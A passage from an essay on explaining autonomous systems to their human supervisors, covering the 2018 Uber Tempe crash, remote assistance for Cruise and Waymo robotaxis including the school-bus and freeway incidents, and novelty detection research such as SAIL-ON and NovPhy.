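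Sixteen people are enough to find common needs. If they are a random sample and answer independently, a need that one worker in ten would mention has about an 81 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) of coming up at least once. A need that only one in 50 would mention has about a 28 percent chance. Interviewing more people would help find these rarer needs, but it would help much less with needs that arise only in events that none of the scenarios included.

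People also struggle to ask about causes that have not occurred to them. None of the car owners surveyed by Gröber and colleagues suspected a hacker unless the display mentioned one, and nuclear workers may similarly overlook software causes. They may also feel obliged to ask for every safety detail, whether or not they would use it. Luckcuck and colleagues mention a method that tries to avoid this kind of bias by giving people short stories involving ethical requirements instead of asking about the requirements directly.

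*How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (Klünder, 2025) compared focus groups, interviews and online surveys at a German IT consulting company, since methods differ in how much detail they capture. *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (2026) tested whether 13 participants could identify explanation needs using only use cases, which are written descriptions of how people will use a system. Different systems prompted different numbers and types of needs, which suggests that participants were responding to the descriptions and not just repeating a standard list. The method is attractive because it needs only documents, but use cases mainly describe what a system is meant to do, so they seem poorly suited to finding out what people need explained when it does something else.

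Scenarios would probably work better for unexpected events if they described the robot's behaviour and left out the cause. For example, a researcher could tell workers that the rover has been stationary for four minutes and ask what they want to know. From a distance, an operator would see little more than the rover stopping, turning, going to the wrong place, repeating an action or no longer communicating. There are far more possible causes, but many produce the same few behaviours. A worker who asks to see the last camera image before the rover stopped has therefore identified information that would also be needed for causes nobody present has thought of.

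Workers can discover further needs by watching a system run. After watching specific encounters, the ships' officers said they wanted to radio other vessels, which the planner's designers had not provided for. Nuclear operators could likewise supervise a simulated rover while researchers introduced faults without warning and noted every question the operators asked. Once the real rover was in use, the Explainer could save the questions it failed to answer so that designers could add what was missing.

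Designers can add a new type of answer later, but they can't recover data that the rover never stored. Winikoff notes that a complete record could be very large, and that some methods save only key information but still let engineers rewind a program to any point. Those methods reconstruct the program's state but not the scene in front of the camera. It would therefore be sensible for the rover to keep the raw sensor data from the minute or so before each change of plan, unplanned stop and question from the operator, even if no worker asked for it in an interview.

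## The 2018 Tempe crash: a safety driver who was told nothing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, with a safety driver behind the wheel. Unlike most people in the experiments on explanation, the driver was a trained supervisor doing her job. She had completed a three-week course and had supervised the same route 73 times.

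The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to find their causes and does not assign blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

### How the software misjudged her path

The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other", which meant unknown. It predicted the path of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane from the object's earlier positions and the assumption that it would follow the lane.

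Two design choices undermined these predictions. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, as if it had just appeared. The software also assumed that any object it could not identify, which it labelled "other", would stay where it was.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
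| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, which measures distance with laser light) | Standing still; not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still; not in the car's way |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and driving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still; not in the car's way |
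| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer around; the software recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; an alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The driver turns the wheel |

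The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. One correct label might not have been enough for it to predict her path, because it was not designed to assume that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only while the person's label stayed the same.

The sensors had located her, but the software could not account for uncertainty about what she was. It chose one label at a time and predicted her path as if that label were correct. Software that kept several possibilities open, including a person walking across the road, could have slowed the car because one of them was dangerous. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022) argues that slowing down under this uncertainty would probably have been safe, since there were no other cars on the road, and would quite likely have saved her life.

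Uber introduced the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a more abrupt change in speed than its software allowed. During the delay, the software could check the hazard or the driver could take over, but no sound alerted her when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. By then it was too late, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

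### What the driver could know

The car showed the driver none of the labels or predicted paths. The NTSB describes a tablet that showed the route and the car's movement and let her report unusual events, but it mentions no display of detected objects. For 19 minutes, the tablet had presented nothing that needed her input.

A driver watching the road could have recognised Herzberg as a person while the software was still switching its classification of her between "vehicle" and "other". Streetlights lit the road, and nothing blocked the driver's view of Herzberg from the moment the radar detected her. In a police test at the same time of night, an officer driving the car slowly could see a colleague in dark clothing with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

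But even an attentive driver would not have known what the car was about to do. Uber expected its drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not just because the software had mislabelled something. To judge this, a driver would have to guess whether the car had registered the pedestrian. The car was slowing slightly before the impact because it was due to turn right at the next junction. This change was probably too small to feel, but a driver could easily mistake a stronger slowdown for a response to the pedestrian.

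An explanation could also have misled her. If she had asked about the object 3.9 seconds before impact, an accurate report of the software's reasoning would have described a vehicle in the next lane, outside the car's path.

A safety driver should know before setting off that the car may not brake in an emergency. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) cites reporting that the Tempe driver believed an automatic braking system was active. The Volvo had one, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The NTSB concluded, however, that her knowledge of how the automated system worked was not a factor in the crash.

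### Which warning could have helped, and by when

Working backwards from the impact gives the latest useful moment for a warning. The NTSB calculated that the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph, and that an attentive driver would have had to brake about two seconds before impact. This deadline seems too early, because a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at a steady speed in the same time. With the braking force the NTSB used, the car would stop in about 70 feet, which it covers in 1.1 seconds at 44 mph. Full braking 1.1 seconds before impact should therefore have been just enough, if the brakes took effect immediately.

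The driver also needed time to react. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) points out that the 0.2 seconds she got is roughly a human reaction time, which leaves no time for braking. If she needed 1.5 seconds to look up, understand the danger and brake, the alert had to sound at least 2.6 seconds before impact. If she needed three seconds, as she did earlier in the trip to respond to an alert that the system was disengaging, it had to sound at least 4.1 seconds before impact. *Fast or Accurate?* cites a figure of 17 seconds for a driver to regain full control, but hard braking requires much less than full control.

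In a Volvo simulation that assumed perfectly working sensors, the car's original collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, leaving the driver about 1.4 seconds to start braking. If she did nothing, the car's automatic braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact. It prevented the collision in 17 of 20 simulated versions of Herzberg's walk and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

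With so little time, a useful message could not be much more than a loud sound, perhaps from the side where the danger was. Once the driver looked up, she could see for herself that a person was crossing.

Gilpin's *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection* proposes a much fuller message for a simulated version of this crash. The message recommends that the car "veer and slow down", and adds that the car is going too fast to stop suddenly, that the vision system is inconsistent and that the lidar is more reliable. It is 42 words long and would take about 17 seconds to read aloud, three times as long as the period from first detection to impact. Gilpin's design is mainly meant to help the car's components resolve their disagreements, so this is not a serious flaw. However, the simulation predates the release of the accident data and attributes the changing labels to the cameras. The NTSB's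 timeline attributes them to the lidar, the sensor that Gilpin's system would have relied on.

### Would an unstable label make a good alarm?

The car's software changed its label for Herzberg for the third time about 3.8 seconds before impact. An alarm triggered by that change would have given the driver 2.7 seconds to start braking. Even if she had taken three seconds, full braking would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to a little over 20.

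Such a rule is easy to choose after the fact. *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2026) warns about hindsight bias, which leads people who know how an accident ended to overestimate what others could have foreseen. To tell whether the alarm would be useful, engineers would need to know how often labels change when nothing is wrong.

A simple measure of label stability is the flip-rate used in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026), the share of pairs of consecutive frames between which the label changes. For example, five changes over 51 frames give a flip-rate of 10 percent. The NTSB's timeline covers only Herzberg, so we can't tell from it whether her label was less stable than those of the bushes, parked cars and cyclists the car had passed safely.

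In other systems, labels seem to change often even in harmless scenes. The roadside system in *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) labeled 47 of 48 objects correctly for most of the time it tracked them, but it could give an object several labels in turn while estimating its size. An alarm that counted every label change would sound for some of these objects too, and a driver who hears many false alarms may start to ignore them.

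Engineers can smooth the labels, but this may hide the instability that warns of a problem. The traffic-sign reader in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) picks the most frequent of its last five labels once the evidence is strong enough. *LSRE* (2025) applies filtering over time to a different kind of monitor, which detects risky situations. The filtering cut false alarms in harmless simulated driving from 8.29 to 0.98 percent of frames. Smoothing can work well for a display, but a driver who sees only a steady label can't tell that the software is having trouble, so an alarm based on instability would need the original labels.

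A better alarm would sound only if an object with an unstable label also kept moving towards the car's path, as Herzberg did. This would avoid false alarms about stationary objects such as roadside bushes. To detect this movement, the software must keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes.

Uber made this and several other changes after the crash. According to the NTSB, when Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash, the software labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber tested its own software on a crash it already knew about, so the result is not strong evidence of how the software would handle other situations. But it suggests that the sensors had collected enough information for the car to stop without the driver's help.

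### What investigators asked afterwards

A supervisor in the driver's position needs to know whether something is in the way and whether the car will stop for it. *Explaining Explanations to Society* (2019) points out that after a crash, people want to know why it happened and whether anyone could have prevented it. The NTSB published its answers 20 months after the crash.

The crash investigators asked why the software had discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, why it had waited a second before responding, and why the Volvo's own braking was off. The braking was off because Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands if both sent one. This information helped Uber's engineers fix the problem but would have been useless to a driver with two seconds to act.

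Investigators could also check the driver's statements against recorded data. She said she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she had not interacted with it. Streaming service records showed that a television programme had been playing on her account throughout the trip. Because of a slight communication delay, however, the recorded data do not show whether the car had begun its planned slowdown before she took the wheel.

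Investigators can use the same evidence to examine who was responsible for what, the subject of *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024). The paper notes that prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

### The driver who was not watching

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. She was looking down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. Her last downward glance began six seconds before impact and lasted about five seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

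The NTSB also found that Uber had contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and a failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that usually works. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed from its cars the second worker, who watched the car's path on a laptop and noted unusual events. The cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk also contributed, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement, as did Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

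In a separate statement, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, accused Uber of complacency too, for deciding that it no longer needed the second worker because testing was going so well. His criticism fits a system safety principle that Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, takes from the engineer Nancy Leveson: operator error is a product of the environment in which it occurs.

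An explanation shown on a screen cannot help a supervisor who is not watching. The driver was no more likely to read a message about unstable labels than to notice a person in the road. A sound could still have reached her, since she responded to the earlier alert within three seconds while the programme was already playing. But that is a single case, and the alert was familiar and made clear exactly what she had to do.

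After the crash, Uber put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to the driver's supervisor when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds. The chime depends only on where the driver is looking, so it can work even when the driving software has misjudged a hazard. In the three minutes before the crash, the driver looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds.

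## Robotaxis: when the car asks a remote assistant

The safety driver in Tempe was in the car and could have seen Elaine Herzberg by looking up. A robotaxi, or self-driving taxi, usually has nobody at the wheel. When its software can't determine what to do, it can contact a remote assistant, who may be in another state and sees the street only through the car's cameras.

Supervisors usually question the system, as when a ship's officer asks the software why it chose a route. A robotaxi instead sends a question to its remote assistant, who has to understand what prompted the question before she can give a useful answer. Unlike a passenger with a question, she also affects what the car does next.

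### From the question to the answer

A remote assistant advises the car but leaves the steering to its software, which therefore has to decide what to do with the advice.

Robotaxi companies publish little about the screens their assistants use. Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, found no published description of the process either, so they asked nine experts to set it out. Each had at least a year's experience with remotely operated vehicles. For remote assistance, the process they described runs roughly like this:

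1. The software recognises that it cannot handle a situation.
2. It notifies an assistant and brings the car to a safe state, usually a standstill.
3. The assistant connects to the car, watches the video and works out what is going on.
4. The assistant plans a path by setting a series of points on the road, called waypoints, and confirms it.
5. The software approves the assistance and drives the path, with its own driver-assistance systems still running.
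6. The car goes back to driving itself, while the assistant watches and can step in.

Sometimes the assistant only answers a question and the software plans the path. The experts did not settle some parts of the process, such as whether the assistant asks to take over or the car hands over control automatically.

Remote staff may have plenty of work besides guiding cars. Correa-Jullian, McCullough and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Hazard Identification for Autonomous Driving Systems Fleet Operations*, analysed what could go wrong in a typical robotaxi fleet. In that fleet, remote staff give cars waypoints or send them somewhere else, but they also talk to passengers, call the emergency services after a crash and send out a recovery team.

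The whole process depends on the first step, since the assistant gets no request if the software doesn't register a problem.

### Cruise: moving before anyone had checked

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over to clear the lane, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

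Pulling over after a minor collision is sensible because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard, but here it made the crash worse. The next month Cruise recalled 950 cars, telling regulators that their software could try to pull over after a crash when the car should stay where it was. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

Cruise had remote staff, but the car began to pull over without waiting for them. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported that within minutes the car sent staff a video that showed the impact but not the car then dragging a woman underneath it.

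It might have helped if the software had told the remote assistant that it had registered a side impact and was about to pull over, and had asked whether anyone was close to the car. An assistant who had just seen a person disappear in front of the bumper would have noticed that "side impact" was wrong. This is a guess, and it assumes that the car would have waited for the reply.

In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child near an elementary school, stopped in its lane almost immediately and waited. The child walked to the kerb with minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb. The child was in plain view, so this case doesn't show that an assistant would have spotted someone under the car. Outward-facing cameras might not have shown a person there.

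### Two ways to pass a school bus

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and swings out a stop sign to pick up or drop off children. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for these buses and then drove past them.

Waymo's explanation appears in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States. Waymo's software is designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles such as buses. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, it could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could then drive on.

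In the first known case, on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta slowed to 5 mph and then drove past a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report of the incident (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*). Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November to prioritize staying stopped. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

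In these cases, the software responded to the bus but then gave too much weight to another goal. If it had displayed its reason for moving off, anyone watching could have seen the mistake, because a car facing a bus that has stopped for children isn't holding the bus up. But the software already had a reason to go, so nothing obvious would have prompted it to request help. Waymo's report doesn't mention remote assistance.

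On 12 January 2026, almost two months after the fix, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, did ask for help. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather, a school bus stopped on an undivided road to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The Waymo car, which was empty and coming the other way, stopped for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Novi the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

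The assistant replied "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

In its account, the NTSB doesn't say what the assistant saw, how long they had to look, or whether they could have answered "I can't tell", so the cause of the wrong answer is unknown. Before the assistant answered, four cars with human drivers had passed the bus, three in one direction and one in the other. Seeing them pass might have led the assistant to think the signals were off, although the investigators have not said so.

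The wording of the question may also have been a problem, because it combines two questions: whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. "No" could mean that the vehicle was an ordinary bus, or that it was a school bus with its lights off. With two separate questions, the software could have compared each answer with what its own sensors had detected. Nothing in the wording indicated that the car would drive past the bus if the assistant said no.

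### How much should one "No" count?

The car had stopped for the bus before it contacted the remote assistant, so its software presumably assigned some probability to the signals being on. The assistant's answer is further evidence, and how much it should change that estimate depends on how confident the software was and how often assistants make mistakes.

Suppose the software put the chance that the signals were active at 90 percent. Suppose also that assistants wrongly say "No" 2 percent of the time when the signals are on, and correctly say "No" 98 percent of the time when they are off. (All these figures are invented.) After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is

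(0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) ≈ 16 percent.

That is about one in six, far too high for driving past a bus full of children. If the software had started at 50 percent, the same answer would have lowered the chance to 2 percent.

If a second assistant also said "No" in the first case, and the two assistants' mistakes were independent, the chance would fall to about 0.4 percent. But both could make the same mistake if, for example, glare hid the lights in the video.

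The car could also wait. Waiting holds up some traffic if the signals are off, but driving past could kill a child if they are on. The software should therefore need much stronger evidence to go than to wait, and a single "No" that contradicts the car's sensors is weak evidence.

### Did the fix work?

NHTSA opened a new investigation on 6 November 2026, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). The investigation, called a recall query, covers 2,895 vehicles and will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished updating its cars, according to Reuters in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

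Most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it made them much rarer, because only eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the update, while almost a year passed between the update and the query. Outsiders can't work out the rate because NHTSA's filing keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The same post quotes Waymo as saying that it has had no citations since March.

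The incidents continued for a while. Austin's school district recorded 19 in the 2025–26 school year, including one in which a student was still in the road. According to The Robot Report, five came after Waymo assured the district that it had updated the software. The NTSB is also investigating a case from 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

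The fix may have stopped the software from prioritizing traffic flow over waiting for a bus, but it could not stop a remote assistant from giving a wrong answer. The January case suggests that the software would act on such an answer. NHTSA will need to separate the cases in which the car proceeded on its own from those in which an assistant gave it false information. A Senate investigation has raised concerns about how companies use remote assistants, according to School Bus Fleet.

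### Into a closed freeway

A car on a freeway has much less time to ask a remote assistant a question than one that has stopped for a bus. In 2026, several Waymo cars drove into construction zones that their software had not recognised or not treated as the main danger.

Waymo described the first cases in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo blamed software that failed to recognise the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It suspended freeway driving, updated the software and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

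On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101. It also restricted freeway driving in its other cities.

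KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that the DMV pointed out that these incidents followed the restrictions and corrective measures it had seen after May. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban. The DMV has given no date for lifting it.

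Neither Waymo nor the DMV has said what part, if any, remote assistants played in November. One measure in the earlier recall was to allow more remote assistance once a car has entered a freeway construction zone. This could help get the car out safely, but by then it is already among workers and machinery.

If the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, it has no reason to request help, so an assistant can do little to stop the car from entering. Even if the software does request help, the answer may come too late. If an assistant took ten seconds to look at the video and reply, a car going 65 mph would travel almost 1,000 feet in that time. Stopping in a live freeway lane to wait would be dangerous. The June update made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, which at least gives an assistant more time.

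Road agencies know about planned closures in advance, so remote staff could warn a car before it reaches a closed ramp. Waymo's recall report describes changes of this kind in little detail. Staff could also reroute other cars after one enters a closure by mistake. Three cars entered the same closure on Route 101, and if they were more than a minute or two apart, an alert about the first could have given someone time to reroute the others. An assistant dealing with one car at a time might not notice that several have made the same mistake.

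In both recalls, the software pursued a reasonable goal at the wrong time. This was true of the school bus cases and, as Waymo describes them, at least some of the May cases. A supervisor might have missed this if she knew what the car had detected but not what it was trying to do.

### What the experts wanted on the screen

After describing the process, Wolf and Diermeyer's nine experts rated 57 kinds of information that a screen could show, from vehicle speed to oil temperature. The researchers had collected these from more than 60 existing displays. Five experts, chosen at random, rated the items for remote driving, and the other four rated them for remote assistance. They scored each item as 0 (irrelevant), 1 (nice to have) or 2 (necessary), separately for each stage from before the handover to after it.

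The researchers then built a mock-up of a remote assistance screen and tested it online with 36 non-experts, mostly young men. The participants guided a car about 50 metres through a series of photographs by clicking on the road, then rated the items on the screen using the same scale.

These are some of the average ratings for the stage when the assistant is helping the car:

| Item | Experts | Online participants |
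|---|---|---|
| Camera video | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Vehicle speed | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Who is in control | 2.00 | 1.47 |
| Type of control in use | 2.00 | 1.28 |
| The car's predicted path | 1.75 | 1.56 |
| Map | 1.75 | 1.14 |
| Highlighted obstacles | 1.50 | 1.53 |
| Whether outside sound is on | 1.50 | 0.64 |
| Open doors | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Confidence score | 0.75 | Not on the screen |
| Explanation | 0.50 | Not on the screen |

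The two groups disagreed most about sound from outside the car, which the experts rated higher. The experts also gave higher ratings to the map, the quality of the network connection and the display of who was in control. The participants cared more about ordinary car information, such as doors and gears. The task probably explains much of this, because the participants worked from photographs, with nobody speaking to them from the pavement and no live connection to lose. A real assistant has to deal with people outside the car and with connection failures, so the experts' ratings are the better guide here.

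The low ratings for explanations and confidence scores are harder to reconcile with the view that an assistant needs to know why the car is asking. Both fell below "nice to have", so Wolf and Diermeyer left them off the screen. But with four experts, an average of 0.50 could mean that one thought explanations were necessary and the other three thought them irrelevant. The experts also rated only information that would stay on the screen permanently, so the study did not cover a short message that arrives with a question and then disappears.

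The remote driving group's ratings give this reading some support. Its five experts rated explanations 1.40 on average for the moment the car hands over, and 0.60 for the time when the person is driving. Confidence scores showed the same pattern, at 1.20 and 0.40. So these experts wanted the reason mostly when the car asked for help, and less afterwards. But the remote assistance group rated explanations 0.50 at every stage, and with such small groups the difference could be chance.

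The experts in the remote assistance group wanted to see what the software had detected and what it expected to happen. They gave high ratings to highlighted obstacles and the car's own path, and also to predicted collisions (1.75) and the predicted positions of other road users (1.50). In the terms used for ships, they wanted transparency more than explanation, much like the nautical students who asked to fast-forward the manoeuvre.

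Adding more to the screen can make it harder to use. Four of the online participants complained that it already held too much for the task. A version that hid some items while the car drove itself scored higher for ease of use, and people finished 16 percent faster with it. But everyone used this version second, in the same street as the first, so practice may explain the improvement.

### What to send with the question

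Wolf and Diermeyer tested a screen but not the wording of the car's questions, so we used the events and the experts' ratings to infer what an assistant needs along with a question.

The remote assistant needs to know what the software has detected. In Austin, a message could have shown that the car had stopped for a large yellow vehicle and had detected flashing red lights, with a close-up of the lights. If the software had instead mistaken a delivery van for a bus, the assistant could have corrected it. Without this information, she knows what she is being asked to confirm but not what prompted the request. After the Cruise collision, the words "side impact" would have been the most useful part of any message, because they would have revealed that the software had misclassified the collision.

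She also needs to know what the car will do with each answer. For a school bus, this might look as follows:

| Answer | What the car does | What happens if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The signals are on | Waits | It holds up traffic |
| The signals are off | Drives past | It could hit a child |
| I can't tell | Waits and asks a second assistant | A short delay |

An assistant who knows that answering "No" will send the car past the bus has a reason to look again before she answers. Knowing what the car will do also lets her catch a bad plan when the question is harmless. If a car asked whether a lane was clear and added that it would use the lane to get around some police vehicles, that plan would matter more than whether the lane was clear.

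The car's uncertainty is harder to present well. The experts gave confidence scores a low rating, perhaps because a single number, like the rover's "70 percent", doesn't show what is uncertain. If the message were "This is definitely a school bus, but its lights may or may not be flashing", the assistant would know to check the lights.

But telling her how confident the software is could make her answer less valuable. If she reads that the lights are probably off, she may agree without checking, and the car will then treat her agreement as independent evidence. The car could avoid this by asking first and showing the software's estimate only if her answer differs from it. In Austin, if the software had detected flashing lights, it could have responded to the "No" by showing the assistant the frames where it detected them and asking for confirmation before the car moved. This would have kept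 the car, which had already stopped, waiting a few more seconds.

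## Systems built to notice that a situation is new

The Waymo cars that drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix had failed to recognise the signs, so nothing prompted them to contact a remote assistant. Some software is designed to detect that a situation is new, even when it cannot identify what is in front of it.

Computer scientists call recognizing that a situation is new "novelty detection", or "out-of-distribution detection" when the comparison is with training data. They have tested it mostly in games and on recorded or computer-generated driving, and very little of this work involved supervisors.

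### A score, a threshold and a flag

A novelty detector scores how much each observation differs from past data and flags the observation if its score exceeds a threshold. *AI Autonomy* (Liu, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple version for software that sorts objects into classes. The software measures how far a new object is from the training examples of each class and uses the smallest distance as the novelty score.

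In the harbour full of floating saunas, the ship's image classifier might place a sauna 5 standard deviations from a typical houseboat, 7 from a typical ferry and 11 from a typical buoy (these figures are invented). The sauna's score is the smallest distance, 5. With a threshold of 4, the detector flags the sauna as new. With a threshold of 6, it does not, and the classifier labels the sauna a houseboat. A lower threshold catches more new objects but also flags more odd-looking houseboats.

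Liu and colleagues distinguish objects absent from the software's training data from familiar objects in an unlikely place, such as a deer on a crowded city street. A detector that scores each object separately would not flag the deer, because deer and streets are both in its training data. It would also need to estimate how likely a deer is to appear on such a street.

Other detectors compare events with predictions. The method in *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tracks the errors a car's software makes when it predicts how traffic will move. One large error may only mean that somebody braked, so the method looks for a lasting change in the errors. It also allows for two patterns of error in normal driving, so a difficult but familiar stretch of road does not have to count as new.

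Software that waits to confirm that a change is lasting takes longer to detect it. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats this as a trade-off in which a stricter limit on false alarms often slows detection. The delay matters less after an event, when the software can examine the whole recording, including what happened next.

### What SAIL-ON counted as new

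SAIL-ON, a US military research programme that ended in 2023, tested novelty detection with changes that the systems' designers could not prepare for. When DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's research agency, announced the programme, it noted that AI systems could beat the best players at chess and Go but adapted badly to changing weather, unfamiliar terrain or an enemy's surprise moves.

SAIL-ON defined novelty as a situation that violates the stated or unstated assumptions in an agent's model of the world around it, so the same sauna can be new to one ship and familiar to another. The definition also suggests that a supervisor should be told which assumption failed.

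In *Introduction to open-world AI*, Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) look back on the programme and list its eight kinds of novelty with examples from chess. The ship examples in this table are invented.

| What is new | In chess | For a ship |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns | Saunas float in the harbour |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening strategy | Crewless ferries start crossing the channel |
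| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move | Ferries that used to keep their speed now slow down |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions | The channel buoys swap sides |
| Interactions | Capturing a piece also costs the player a piece | One vessel's wake now pushes another off course |
| Environment | All pieces move forward one square every three turns | The current is much stronger than on any chart |
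| Goals | A player must capture one piece of each type to win | Protesters' boats try to block the ship |
| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay | Ice breaks up and drifts into the channel |

A detector may cover only some of these. The distance score would probably flag the saunas but not the current or the protesters, whose boats look like other boats.

Ten teams designed agents and six teams tested them. The programme kept the two groups apart because, as Holder and colleagues point out, designers had often tested their own systems, so the novelties were not truly unexpected. However, keeping the novelties secret makes it harder for outside reviewers to verify results.

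Each trial began with normal tasks. Something then changed at a point the agent did not know in advance, and the change lasted for the rest of the trial. A trial counted as a correct detection only if the agent reported novelty after the change and never before it. The testers also measured how many tasks went by after the change before the agent reported it.

### People and programs at Angry Birds

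*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) used this scoring for Angry Birds, a game in which players fire birds at pigs with a slingshot. The changes to the game included a pig of a new colour, inverted gravity and a slingshot on the other side of the screen. The human players, 47 volunteers aged 20 to 35 with little or no experience of the game, reported after each task whether they had noticed something new.

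The volunteers detected the change in 96 percent of trials, nearly always on the first task after it occurred. They did worst when an existing updraught became stronger, a change they could not see until a bird flew through the updraught.

The programs tracked their own success rates to detect changes. The best program correctly detected about 45 percent of the changes, and took about eight tasks to do so. A program that fired at random detected about 28 percent, so some of the best program's successes may have been luck. A program that always fired straight at the pigs detected about 15 percent, because it usually got the same result before and after the change.

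The scoring favoured the volunteers in one respect. A single false alarm spoiled a trial, and the volunteers played at most four normal tasks before the change, while the programs played up to 40. If the chance of a false alarm were 1 percent per task, about 4 percent of trials would be spoiled over four tasks and about 33 percent over 40. But the programs also had ten times as many tasks after the change in which to notice it.

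These programs detect novelty only through their own failures, so they can't warn a supervisor before something goes wrong. They are far behind current AI, but a more capable system that used the same method would have the same weakness.

### Adapting without saying what is new

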